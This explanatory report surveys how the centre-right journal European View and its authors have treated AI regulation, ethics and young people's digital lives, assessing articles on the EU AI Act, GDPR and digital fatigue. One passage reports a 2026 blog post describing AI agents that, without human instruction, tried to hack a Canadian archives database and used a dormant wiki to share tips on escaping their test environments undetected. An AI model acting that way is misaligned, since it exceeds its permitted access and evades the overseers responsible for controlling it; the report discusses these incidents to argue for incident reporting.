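# European View on artificial intelligence and technology policy

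## The journal, its publisher and its authors

*European View* is a policy journal on European politics, published twice a year and free to read online. It belongs to the Wilfried Martens Centre for European Studies in Brussels (the Martens Centre), the think tank and political foundation of the European People's Party (EPP). The EPP is the centre-right European party that brings together national Christian Democratic and conservative parties. Each issue of the journal has one theme. The autumn 2021 theme was technology, six months after the European Commission proposed a law on artificial intelligence (AI). Technology was a major topic in the autumn 2025 issue on young Europeans. Articles on AI, cybersecurity and disinformation also appear in other issues, going back at least to 2018.

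### The Martens Centre and the EPP

The Martens Centre was founded in 2007 and openly aims to influence policy and promote centre-right ideas. According to its profile on Issuu, it also helps prepare the EPP's programmes and policy documents, and it brings together 26 national foundations tied to EPP member parties. Some of the journal's authors do party work themselves. Dimitar Lilkov, who wrote the journal's 2021 article on AI regulation, also wrote a set of strategic recommendations for the EPP with five others, which is listed among the 2025 publications in the Martens Centre's *Activity Report 2025* (2026).

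The European Parliament funds the Centre but disclaims responsibility for the Centre's publications. Parliament also funds the foundations of other European parties from the same budget, so the grant does not imply endorsement.

Christian Democracy, the older of the EPP's two main traditions, combines support for a market economy with a commitment to human dignity, social obligation and the common good. Much of it grew out of Catholic social teaching. One of its principles is subsidiarity, the idea that a higher authority should leave to a lower one whatever the lower one can handle. Its adherents speak of a "social market economy". Eoin Drea, in a 2018 paper that the Martens Centre (2019) summarised, described the core of that idea as reconciling economic freedom with social security, together with a high level of personal responsibility.

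The tradition can lead people to different views on technology. Those who start from human dignity will want firm limits on machines that judge people, while those who start from economic freedom and subsidiarity will distrust a long, detailed law made in Brussels. *European View* publishes both kinds of argument, sometimes in the same article.

The Martens Centre is still interested in the religious side of the question. Its *Publications* page lists a 2026 paper by Federico Ottavio Reho on *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV addresses artificial intelligence, but Reho uses it mainly to discuss international order.

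### Origins, editing and review

*European View* is older than the think tank that owns it, the Martens Centre. The library record under the Centre's earlier name, the Centre for European Studies, dates the first volume to spring 2005 and lists the journal as twice-yearly from 2008. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' record lists the EPP, the German academic publisher Springer and the American publisher SAGE as its publishers. Springer's archive covers volumes 6 to 16, so the EPP probably published the first five. SAGE took over in 2018, and the Martens Centre described the move as joining a leading portfolio of politics journals.

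Articles are open access, but the terms vary. The autumn 2025 editorial has a Creative Commons CC BY licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse the text, even for profit, if they credit the original. The editorial in the Martens Centre's *European View Spring 2023* (2023) has a version of the licence that does not allow commercial reuse.

The Centre has editorial control of the journal. Tomi Huhtanen is editor-in-chief of the journal and executive director of the Centre, according to the Martens Centre's *EV Spring 2026 Event Programme* (2026), and Sara Pini, the assistant editor-in-chief, edited both issues of 2025. The Centre also chooses the themes. Mikuláš Dzurinda, the Centre's president and a former prime minister of Slovakia, wrote in the spring 2023 editorial that "we at the Wilfried Martens Centre" had decided to devote the issue to the economy.

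It is less clear how individual articles are accepted. The Centre for European Studies record has the label "Refereed/Peer-reviewed", but the Centre's own description of the journal, nearly identical in its activity reports for 2018 and 2025, mentions no referees. It emphasises the journal's "hybrid nature", meaning that academics and experts write alongside senior politicians, with presidents and prime ministers as regular authors. The library label alone doesn't show who the referees are, or whether a former minister's essay goes through the same checks as a scholar's, so it probably deserves less weight here than it would for a specialist academic journal.

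The journal is written by and for politicians, opinion makers and academics. The Martens Centre also runs a podcast in which authors discuss their articles. An episode released in April 2026 shares its title with an article from the previous autumn, "Are young Europeans tired of the digital world?". For the spring 2026 issue, the Centre held an afternoon of panels in Brussels, where the speakers included a member of the European Parliament.

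### How an issue is built

The autumn 2025 issue of the Martens Centre's *European View* shows the usual pattern. Its theme is "A lost generation? The challenges and hopes of European youth". Dzurinda opens with a two-page editorial, and the main section follows with nine articles on the theme, each six to fourteen pages long. Three concern technology. Maurizio Sacconi writes about generative AI at work, Francesco Sismondini about digital fatigue and Giulia Maria Galli about disinformation. The other six cover pensions, housing, youth protest, academic freedom, defence and fairness between generations.

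The next five articles cover current affairs unrelated to the theme, including Latin American trade and the supply of critical medicines. They are followed by a satirical review of the EU–US trade deal, which would be unusual in most peer-reviewed journals. The issue closes with executive summaries of six of the Centre's own papers, including one on the future of NATO and one on the Middle East. A reader who cites the journal should know whether a passage comes from an article or from one of these summaries.

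The format leaves limited room for proof. Sacconi's article covers AI law, schooling, pay and company organisation in six pages, including references. That is enough space to state a position and cite a few studies, but hardly enough to test a claim against rival explanations.

### Who writes on technology

Lilkov works at the Centre, and his 2021 article is one of several policy pieces he has worked on there. He explained the EU's data protection law for the Centre in 2018, and in 2025 he edited a policy brief by Jan Czarnocki on reforming that law and the AI Act. Kai Zenner, who wrote about the European Parliament's role in digital governance in the same issue as Lilkov's 2021 article, advises an EPP member of that Parliament.

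Two authors are former politicians. Michał Boni, who wrote in 2021 on the ethics of collaboration between people and AI, had been Poland's minister for digital affairs and a member of the European Parliament. Sacconi is a former Italian labour minister, and the journal lists his affiliation as the Istituto Bruno Leoni, a free-market think tank.

The academics Jana Mišić and Raluca Csernatoni both wrote for the 2021 issue, Mišić on ethics and governance and Csernatoni on technology in the transatlantic relationship. Csernatoni has continued to write about technology. The *Other Publications* list of CSDS, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, includes a July 2026 piece by her on AI for the European Court of Auditors.

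Sismondini signs the opening letter in an edition of BullsEye, the magazine of European Democrat Students. Vladimir Kljajic, the organisation's secretary general, wrote in an earlier edition that it represents students and contributes to European policy within the EPP's framework. This tie to the EPP's political family is relevant to Sismondini's article on young Europeans and the digital world.

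How far readers can rely on these authors depends more on the kind of claim than on who makes it. A statement about what a law requires is easy to check against the law. Zenner has access to the workings of the Parliament that few academics have, but he also works for one of the sides. Forecasts about investment or innovation need outside evidence, whoever makes them. The recommendations are advocacy, mostly presented as such.

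Articles often mix checkable evidence with policy argument on the same page. Sacconi, for example, cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers, by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, on how generative AI affects critical thinking. He then uses it to argue against heavy regulation, although the survey did not cover regulation.

The Centre picks the themes and its director heads the journal, so readers who want the case for stricter technology rules made by the left or by digital-rights groups will need other sources. *European View* is good evidence of what people in and around Europe's largest party thought about AI at a given date, and which arguments they expected to persuade their colleagues.

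### Technology in the journal, 2018 to 2026

The themes in Springer's archive for 2008, 2009 and 2014 to 2017 include ageing, the market economy, populism and the eurozone, and none is about technology. From 2018 on, the issues with technology in them include these:

- **April 2018**, *Making globalisation and automation work for us* (2018): Gonçalo Carriço on a human-centred view of AI, and Alex Leveringhaus on an ethical framework for robots.
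- **October 2018**, *Bigger, better, braver*: articles on growth that treat the technological revolution as a test of Europe's economic unity.
- **October 2021**, *Europe’s digital future* (2021): eight articles on digital policy, from platform rules and cybersecurity to AI.
- **April 2022**, *The changing realities of EU defence cooperation* (2022): Edward Hunter Christie on transatlantic defence cooperation in AI.
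- **November 2022**, *Contemporary regional threats and challenges in Europe* (2022): Iva Tasheva and Ilana Kunkel on the EU's cybersecurity framework, and Vagelis Papakonstantinou on states as platforms under the new EU rules.
- **Spring 2023**, the Martens Centre's issue on the economy: Jonáš Syrovátka, Nikola Hořejš and Sarah Komasová on a model for measuring the effect of disinformation on elections.
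- **November 2024**, *Overcoming the geography of discontent* (2024): Peter Hefele on the future of work.
- **October 2025**, the Martens Centre's issue on youth: Sacconi, Sismondini and Galli, as above.
- **March 2026**, *Hic sunt leones* (2026): Zsuzsa Anna Ferenczy on chips and Europe's security.

At the panels on 8 September 2026, the Martens Centre still presented the spring issue as its latest. Henna Virkkunen, who wrote for the journal on globalisation in April 2018 and on the EU's mutual defence clause in April 2022, took part in the Centre's main annual forum in 2025 as an EU commissioner.

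### Digital risk in Dzurinda's 2025 editorial

Dzurinda names three core problems for young Europeans: economic insecurity, "the digital divide and disinformation", and the rise of populism and extremism. On the second, he writes about a "constant flood of disinformation" and the isolating effect of social media, which he says erode trust and make it hard to tell fact from fiction. He does not discuss unequal access to technology, the usual meaning of "digital divide". He refers to AI only indirectly, in a remark that automation overshadows promising careers.

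He then connects the digital problem to politics. For his own generation, he writes, the enemy was the Iron Curtain; now disinformation and emotional manipulation put up "virtual walls" between people and between nations. He blames demagogues and ideological extremes, and does not list technology companies, privacy, market power or the safety of AI systems among the causes. He proposes giving young people the tools to find their way through the information around them, which leaves much of the work to schools and to young people themselves.

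The editorial has no figures or references, so it is not evidence that disinformation has the effects Dzurinda fears. It warns readers about disinformation before they reach the articles, but the first article, by Sacconi, treats over-regulation as the greater danger.

The tone was more optimistic in 2018. In its summary of that year's spring issue, the Martens Centre called technological development the natural evolution of society and warned against people who turn their backs on change. Part of the difference surely comes from the themes, since the 2018 issue dealt with automation and the later one with troubled youth.

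### Three EU laws

Dzurinda mentions no digital law by name. His authors do, and three come up repeatedly.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its 99 articles set out when companies and public bodies may process personal data and give people rights over that data, such as the right to see it. National authorities can fine offenders up to 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover. At the outset, Lilkov saw the GDPR as a test of whether EU policymakers could protect users without stifling business, and the journal's authors still treat it as one. The Martens Centre had high hopes for it in 2018, when Lilkov thought Europe might export the model to other regions. By 2025 the Centre was publishing Czarnocki's proposal to keep strict rules for dominant holders of data and lighten them for low-risk ones.

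The Digital Services Act (DSA), which was still a proposal in October 2021 and was adopted in 2022, governs online platforms. They must act on reports of illegal content, explain their moderation decisions to users and protect minors. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to elections. The DSA does not outlaw disinformation as such, since most false statements are legal.

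The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and the final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, followed three years later. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. A few, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must meet strict requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight before they go on the market. Most other uses carry light duties or none. Lilkov assessed the draft in 2021 and Sacconi assessed the final law in 2025, both before the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

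## The EU's AI law as judged in 2021 and in 2025

In 2021 Dimitar Lilkov thought the draft AI Act was risky but much needed. Four years later Maurizio Sacconi thought the finished law was heavy-handed. The text had changed in the meantime, and so had the technology, with ChatGPT coming out about a year after Lilkov's article.

### Lilkov on the draft

Before April 2021, AI governance consisted mostly of pledges. The OECD, the G20 and several large technology companies had published principles. An EU expert group added ethics guidelines in 2019, which some critics dismissed as "ethics-washing" because industry had so much influence in the group. In *Regulating artificial intelligence in the EU*, Lilkov (2021) points out that Chinese companies and state-linked think tanks make much the same commitments. If institutions close to an authoritarian government can pledge trustworthy AI, the pledge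 probably doesn't constrain anyone much.

The draft replaced pledges with binding rules at four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the forbidden uses, namely subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.
- **High risk:** safety components in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices, and stand-alone systems in areas that an annex listed.
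- **Limited risk:** legal if users know that they are dealing with a machine, as with chatbots.
- **Minimal risk:** everything else, which the Commission expected to be the vast majority of systems. Providers could follow voluntary codes of conduct.

Lilkov calls the ban on manipulation laudable but doubts its practical value. A regulator would have to link an algorithm to physical or psychological harm, and the draft set no threshold for psychological harm. His example is the recommendation algorithm on a social media or video platform, which can lead users towards extremist content. Each recommendation may look harmless on its own, so the link to harm would be very hard to prove.

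He reports two gaps that others had found in the facial recognition ban. It covered only live systems, so police could still run the software on recorded footage. It also covered only law enforcement, so other bodies could still use the technology for crowd control or public health.

For costs, Lilkov relies on a study for the Commission, which put compliance at close to €10,000 per product, or up to €30,000 if a company has to buy in services or staff. He treats these figures as rough and adds that differing national laws might cost companies more. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that member states would have legislated on their own. A €30,000 bill is also a far heavier burden for a start-up than for a multinational. The draft offered small companies "regulatory sandboxes", controlled settings for testing new systems under a national authority's supervision. Lilkov wanted more, since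 the usefulness of a sandbox depends on the administration that runs it.

The fines followed the GDPR model but went higher. Forbidden practices and breaches of the data requirements could cost a company €30 million or 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Other breaches could cost €20 million or 4 per cent.

His main worry is that the rules might not be enforced. National data protection authorities had struggled to enforce the GDPR because they lacked staff and money, and he expects the same problem with AI. He also notes that a European AI Board would sit beside the existing European Data Protection Board and a planned European Board for Digital Services, each made up of national representatives and supported by the Commission. He leaves open how the three would work together.

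Lilkov mistakenly writes that each country's supervisory authority would act as the "notified body", a term he uses correctly on the previous page. In the draft, that authority was by default the *notifying authority*, which approves and monitors the notified bodies. These are the organisations, often private testing companies, that inspect high-risk systems. The draft separated the two roles to prevent conflicts of interest, and a notifying authority could not offer inspections. The mistake makes his point about enforcement less clear, because an understaffed regulator and a lax inspector are different problems. He also lists data quality and technical documentation among the duties that apply after a product's launch, but the draft required both beforehand.

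He concludes that the draft would neither make Europe a leader in AI nor stifle innovation. That was a sensible verdict on a draft, since the Parliament and the member states could still fix most of the problems he saw.

### How the law turned out

The EU adopted the AI Act in May 2024 and set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *What to take away from the European law on artificial intelligence*. The Digital Omnibus changed the timetable in July 2026.

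| | Draft of April 2021 | Law as adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | Physical or psychological harm | "Significant harm"; also covers deceptive techniques |
| Police facial recognition | Ban on live use, with exceptions | Same basic ban; use on recorded footage counts as high-risk and needs authorisation |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for public and private bodies |
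| Top fine | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% |
| Fine for most other breaches | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | No specific rules | Duties for all providers, stricter ones for the most powerful models |
| Start of high-risk duties | Two years after entry into force | December 2027 and August 2028 |

The new wording on manipulation only partly answers Lilkov's objection. "Significant harm" can include financial loss, which is easier to measure than psychological damage, but a regulator still has to link the harm to the algorithm. The gap over recorded footage has narrowed.

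The largest addition is a set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which Lilkov's article does not mention. He stressed that the Commission wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A model that can write code, answer medical questions and screen job applicants has no single use, so it had no obvious place among the four risk levels. Under the final law, providers of such models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see this as a shift from reactive to proactive governance,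 but think questions remain about whether the rules can be enforced and will last.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, while enforcement for most high-risk systems still depends on 27 national authorities. Novelli, Trondal and Floridi open their article on the Act's implementation with a sentence that fits Lilkov's view: "Regulation is nothing without enforcement."

Nobody can yet say whether Lilkov's GDPR comparison holds, because the high-risk duties have not started. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). When the Commission proposed the delay, it cited late technical standards and member states that had not yet appointed their authorities, which is at least consistent with what Lilkov feared. The same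 amendment also tightened the law by banning AI "nudification" apps.

Lilkov expected new liability rules to accompany the Act. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to prove their case in court. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised directive on product liability remains in place. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software as well as defective goods, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

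### Zenner on the Parliament

In the abstract of his article for the Martens Centre's 2021 issue, Kai Zenner argued that the European Parliament's working methods "have proven to be unfit for purpose" in digital policy, which affects every sector at once. In his view, the Parliament had so far failed to lead the EU through the digital transformation. He still thought its intellectual freedom, quick decision-making and open debates made it well suited to the job, provided it first carried out comprehensive internal reforms.

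The record since then is mixed. In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, the Parliament added rules for the models behind chatbots to its version of the AI Act. That looks more like leadership than Zenner had expected. The Digital Omnibus fits his diagnosis better. Three committees shared responsibility for it, according to Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*. MLex's *Distribution of digital-amendment roles poses conundrum to EU lawmakers* describes infighting and personal ambitions as members divided up the work.

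Zenner worked on the AI Act and defended it in an interview for Simmons & Simmons' *EU AI Act* (2024), where he called it "no regulatory monster". A year later, in *Europäische Souveränität*, he counted 133 EU legal initiatives for the digital sector, 101 of them already in force. The two views are compatible, because a well-prepared law can still be hard to follow among a hundred others.

### Sacconi on the finished law

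The only article on AI regulation listed on the contents page of European View (2025), *Creativity or submission* (Sacconi, 2025), is far more hostile than anything in Lilkov. Sacconi argues that the EU introduced prohibitions before anyone had fully understood generative AI, and that it was wrong to believe rules could restrain the technology. He calls for "strong deregulation" and, at least for now, soft law (guidelines, technical standards, codes of conduct and collective agreements) with close monitoring.

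The objection about timing has some force, because the Commission wrote its draft before ChatGPT existed and lawmakers later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The objection is weaker against the prohibitions, which Sacconi singles out. They cover practices such as social scoring, and a legislator doesn't need to know how the next model will work to decide that governments should not rank citizens by their behaviour.

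His more original claim is that strict rules make workers afraid of civil or criminal liability, so they protect themselves by letting the machine decide. Over time they hand over more and more decisions and lose their own judgement. Deregulation, he argues, would free them to use the machines creatively.

This is true only if the rules make workers afraid, the fear makes them defer to the machine, and the deference wears down their judgement. His only evidence, the survey of knowledge workers, concerns just the last of these steps.

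Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had used it for, from drafting emails to looking up case law, and reported thinking critically in about 59 per cent of them. Confidence made the clearest difference. On a five-point scale, each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with odds about 30 per cent higher.

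These are self-reports, and the researchers state that their analysis does not establish causation. Some participants also confused a task that took less effort with one that took less thought. Sacconi quotes two passages as findings, but both come from the paper's introduction, where the researchers summarise older concerns about automation. He also changes the wording of the second. The survey's examples include legal research and a nurse's pamphlet for diabetic patients, although Sacconi describes the research as limited to routine tasks.

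The researchers did not ask about the AI Act or compare workers in the EU with workers elsewhere, and Poland is the only EU member among the five countries with the most participants. Age made no significant difference, which is relevant to an article about young Europeans.

The survey's evidence on fear of consequences points against Sacconi's account. Of the 319 participants, 116 mentioned possible bad outcomes as a reason to think critically. One pharmacist double-checked a document because an error could have led to her suspension. Personal accountability made her more careful with the machine's output, whereas Sacconi's account implies that she would use the output to shield herself from blame.

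The law also fits Sacconi's argument poorly. The AI Act places its duties on the companies that develop or use AI systems and gives individual employees very little to fear. It requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people who can override the output, and it specifically mentions the tendency to trust a machine too much. These duties had not taken effect when he wrote, and the Commission had already announced it would drop the liability directive.

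A weaker version of the claim may still be right. A doctor who wrongly overrules a diagnostic system could have more to justify than one who follows it. But this pressure to follow the system comes from malpractice law and hospital rules, so it would remain if the EU repealed the AI Act.

Sacconi's economic case is also poorly supported. He writes that investment flowed to the United States as soon as President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but gives no figures. Lilkov already described Europe as behind the United States and China in 2021, when the EU had no AI law, so the AI Act cannot have caused the gap, though it could still widen it. Sacconi also describes China as free of constraints that protect users, although China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023. Raluca Csernatoni, who wrote for the 2021 issue, takes nearly the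 opposite view of deregulation. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) warns that it could weaken democratic oversight and cause the EU to lose its credibility as a setter of norms. She instead favours more investment and European digital infrastructure.

His remedies are better than his diagnosis. He wants education to combine moral, theoretical and practical learning, with apprenticeships on the German model. The survey gives this some support. Workers who felt able to do a task themselves were more likely to check what the AI produced, and Lee and colleagues suggest that building expertise may help. He also wants workers to have a say in company strategy and a share of the profits, which could help with people like the marketing writer in the survey who left all checking to another part of the team.

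Sacconi's recommendation of work towards objectives, with bonuses tied to results, is riskier. In all, 44 participants said they lacked the time to think critically. One of them, a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time. A badly chosen target could lead to the submission to machines that Sacconi wants to prevent.

The AI Act already contains a good deal of soft law. Companies can show that they meet the high-risk requirements by following technical standards, and providers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice, but legally binding duties back both. Sacconi does not explain what would happen to a company that ignored a guideline, and the pledges that Lilkov described in 2021 had the same weakness.

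### The Centre's work outside the journal

On the Martens Centre's blog in December 2023, Panagiotis Kakolyris welcomed the political agreement on the AI Act as "a historic victory for European values". But he worried about speed, noting that OpenAI had moved from one version of its model to the next in less time than the EU needed to pass the text between two institutions.

Jan Czarnocki's policy brief of December 2025 takes a position between those of Kakolyris and Sacconi. He would rebuild the GDPR around a duty of loyalty, under which anyone who processes personal data must act in the best interests of the people affected. The duty would become stricter as the risk grows, and the EU could then simplify the AI Act. This is a more careful way to lighten the rules than Sacconi's, because it keeps powerful holders of data under strict control. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover AI that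 causes harm without processing personal data, such as a faulty safety component in a machine that injures someone. The AI Act would still need its own rules for such cases.

Craig Willy and Omer Bilgin wrote about a different danger in a post on 28 October 2026, the day before an EU–Canada summit in Montreal. They describe AI agents that tried twice, in May and June, to hack a database of Library and Archives Canada. The Canadian government learned of it only in late September. Other agents spent weeks using a dormant German wiki to exchange tips on escaping the restrictions of their test environment. In both cases, an American AI company was still training, testing or internally using the agents, and no human had told them to do this.

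Willy and Bilgin propose that the EU and Canada share information on such incidents and near-misses, agree on a common reporting format and hold joint crisis exercises from 2027. They would build on existing bodies, starting with an arrangement between the EU's AI Office and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The reporting format would draw on the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. They say the EU is so far the only jurisdiction to have received such a report from a leading AI company under a legal obligation, which is a practical argument for binding rules that Sacconi does not consider. The plan is limited because a company can report only what it has noticed, and the agents on the German wiki went undetected for weeks.

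Neither Lilkov nor Sacconi discusses loss of control over AI systems in this sense, and no title in the autumn 2021 or autumn 2025 issue refers to it. The risks in Lilkov's article come from what companies and governments do to people with AI. Sacconi remarks in his introduction that technology seems increasingly able to generate itself and that people could end up "controlled and led by machines", but he then writes about workers who defer to software by choice. The Centre was familiar with the question of whether humans could retain control over the technology, which was raised in a research paper there in March 2021. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most powerful models must assess.

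## Ethics, human dignity and life online

A company can comply with every article of the AI Act and still sell a product that leaves its users worse off. Jana Mišić, Michał Boni and Francesco Sismondini each argue, for different reasons, that following the law is not enough.

### Are technologies neutral?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt thought that only people, their actions and the context contain values, not objects such as bridges, smartphones or algorithms. In his view, the same algorithm can summarise information or discriminate, depending on who uses it. Mišić (2021), in *Ethics and governance in the digital age*, finds this account insufficient because designers may have built the discrimination into the algorithm, perhaps without meaning to.

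Žiga Turk, a former Slovenian minister, defended Pitt's view on the Martens Centre's blog in February 2024. He wrote that AI works like any other computer program, and that laws should forbid harmful acts whatever the tool. He noted that the commandment against killing does not mention knives, axes or poisons. If Mišić is right, Turk's rule will not cover harms that come from a tool's design and that no user intended. She calls the neutral view "technological determinism", which is a little confusing because the term usually means that technology shapes society by its own logic, nearly the opposite of what Pitt believed.

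Her first case comes from a 1980 essay by Langdon Winner. In Winner's account, the planner Robert Moses had the overpasses on Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, which kept poor and black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach, a park on the Long Island coast. Mišić mistakenly places the parks in Manhattan.

Scholars have disputed the story since at least 1999, when the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out that the parkway rules banned buses anyway. Winner's source, Robert Caro's biography of Moses, contains a possible answer. One of Moses's aides told Caro that a law is easier to change than a bridge. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella found that the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway were about 35 centimetres lower, on average, than those on two similar parkways. Moses may well have meant to exclude people, but if a rule already kept the buses out, the bridges are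 a poor example of an object that excludes people by itself.

The second case is stronger, though not quite for the reason Mišić gives. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40 per cent of them were people of colour, who made up about 20 per cent of Congress. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 per cent, while the company advised police to set a much higher one. Amazon said its own test, on a larger set of faces and at a 99 per cent threshold, gave no false matches.

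Mišić does not mention this dispute. She suggests that the bias might lie in the training data or the model. The ACLU's test cannot settle this, and its 28 errors are too few to measure a racial gap precisely. The default setting is better evidence for her view, because someone at Amazon made a value judgement in choosing how sure the software should be before it reported a match to customers who never opened the settings. Racial bias also appeared in a 2019 study by the US standards agency NIST, which examined 189 algorithms from other developers and found that many produced far more false matches for black and Asian faces than for white ones.

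### Soft impacts and changing values

Laws and risk assessments mostly deal with the "hard" impacts of a technology, which are easy to measure. Mišić wants policymakers to also consider "soft" impacts, meaning how a technology affects well-being, relationships, identity or the social order. For example, data protection law can set how long a city stores footage from facial recognition cameras, but it is less able to address how people's sense of intimacy changes when a camera can recognise them wherever they go.

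She also argues that technology changes the values by which people judge it, a process ethicists call *technomoral change*. Once, only a person could decide what was fair, but now some people expect an algorithm to be fairer than a human. Military drones have changed what soldiers experience and what they feel responsible for. The word "privacy" may stay in use while its meaning changes.

The philosophy behind this is pragmatism, in which values come out of practice. People use their values to evaluate particular situations, then revise those values based on what they learn from the results. They usually don't notice this process because moral judgement has become routine, but they do when a new technology creates a situation that the routine does not cover.

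### Anticipatory ethics at work

Mišić considers general principles such as "AI should be fair" too vague to guide a designer, and standard checklists too rigid, because privacy at home differs from privacy in the street. She recommends the philosopher Philip Brey's method, the anticipatory ethics of technology. It combines forecasting, ethical analysis and consultation, and examines a technology at three levels: the type of technology, the particular artefact and its application.

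An AI companion, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, is a good test case, although she does not use this example. The AI Act places few duties on the provider, mainly to make clear that users are talking to a machine, unless the product falls under the ban on manipulation or on exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children.

At the level of the technology, the analysts would study language models in general. These models produce fluent text whether or not it is true, and people readily treat a fluent machine as someone who understands them. At the level of the artefact, the analysts would study this particular app. They would ask whether it sends messages when a user has been away for a day, whether it agrees with everything, and what happens to the confessions it stores. At the level of application, they would ask who uses the app and when. The same app raises very different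 problems for a widower who chats for twenty minutes after lunch than for a lonely 15-year-old who chats until three in the morning.

The work begins with foresight. Mišić lists several techniques for this, including the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing the others'. The analysts then identify and weigh the ethical issues and take their evaluation to policymakers and other stakeholders. Their recommendations depend on the context. The teenager might get an app that sends no messages at night, while the widower may only need an easy way to delete his data. The analysts would also find a soft impact that no disclosure rule covers, which is that a friend who never gets tired or disagrees could make real friends seem like hard work.

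A regulator today also has to decide whether to judge the app by present values or by those of 2040, when most people may find it normal to confide in a machine. Mišić replies, in effect, that value judgements need not be purely subjective, because people learn from experience. She doesn't explain how to tell learning from just getting used to something.

David Collingridge observed in 1980 that governments can steer a technology while it is new but do not yet know what it will do, and that by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change. Anticipatory ethics tries to avoid this problem, but it can only be as good as its forecasts. Mišić offers no case in which the method improved a law or a product. She also does not say who decides when the stakeholders disagree, as they surely would over the companion app.

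### Boni's human-centred policy

The Martens Centre lists Boni's "The ethical dimension of human–artificial intelligence collaboration" in the same issue of the journal. He had already explained his general position in the Centre's research paper *Artificial Intelligence and Governance: Going Beyond Ethics* (2021), which came out a month before the Commission's draft law. Mišić fears that policymakers will stop at the law, while Boni seems at least as worried that they will stop at ethical principles.

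According to the Martens Centre's summary of the paper, Boni calls for governance based on law, together with democratic oversight, open participation and checks by scientists and society. Developers already study a system's consequences after its release, and Boni would add an impact assessment early in development. He also wants "symmetry of information" between the people who build AI and the workers, citizens and consumers who use it, including practical ways to explain what a system does.

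The AI Act made part of this law. It requires public bodies, and some private ones such as banks that score borrowers, to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. The Commission's draft did not include this duty. The assessment comes later in a product's life than Boni proposed, because the organisation using the system carries it out after the developer has finished.

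Boni's programme is in tension with his sense of urgency. He wrote that the pandemic had shown how useful AI was and that there was no time to lose, but the evidence was weaker than he suggested. In the same month, Michael Roberts and colleagues published a review of 62 machine-learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest scans. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use because of flawed methods or biased data. Scans are only one use of AI in a pandemic, but the review supports the early assessments in Boni's programme more than his call for speed.

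### How tired are young Europeans?

Sismondini's article in the autumn 2025 issue of European View is about the kind of soft impacts Mišić describes, such as lost sleep, poor concentration and loneliness. He defines "digital burnout" as mental and physical exhaustion from excessive use of devices and constant connection. The definition already includes the cause he needs to prove. The World Health Organization uses "burn-out" only for exhaustion from work.

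He writes that children's and adolescents' average screen time rose from about 2.7 to 4.4 hours a day in lockdown, and credits a systematic review by Neza Stiglic and Russell Viner. That review can't be the source, because *BMJ Open* published it in January 2019, a year before the pandemic. The claim is roughly right, though. Sheri Madigan and colleagues pooled 46 studies in 2022 and found a rise from 2.7 to 4.1 hours.

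Sismondini reports in European View that about 22 per cent of Europeans aged 18 to 29 were at risk of depression in 2016, around half in spring 2020 and over 65 per cent in spring 2021. By spring 2022 the share had fallen, but not to its 2016 level. The figures come from Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. "At risk" means a low score on five questions about well-being, such as how often a person has felt cheerful in the past two weeks, and is not a diagnosis. The figures are also hard to compare, because in 2016 interviewers visited a random sample of households, whereas the pandemic survey was an online questionnaire that recruited people partly through social media. Young people's mental health very probably did get worse, but the data are too rough to show that the risk "nearly tripled".

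Sismondini bases his account of what young people want on a 2025 British Standards Institution survey of 16- to 21-year-olds. Of those surveyed, 47 per cent said they would prefer to grow up without the internet, 50 per cent supported a nightly social media curfew, and 68 per cent felt worse about themselves after time on social media. All of them lived in Britain, outside the EU, yet Sismondini opens his next section by describing the 47 per cent as "nearly half of young people". He also reports that most young Americans in a Harris Poll wished that apps such as TikTok or Instagram had never existed, but the published figures were 47 per cent for TikTok and 34 per cent for Instagram. Only 17 per cent wished the same of the internet itself, which is hard to reconcile with the British result and suggests that answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

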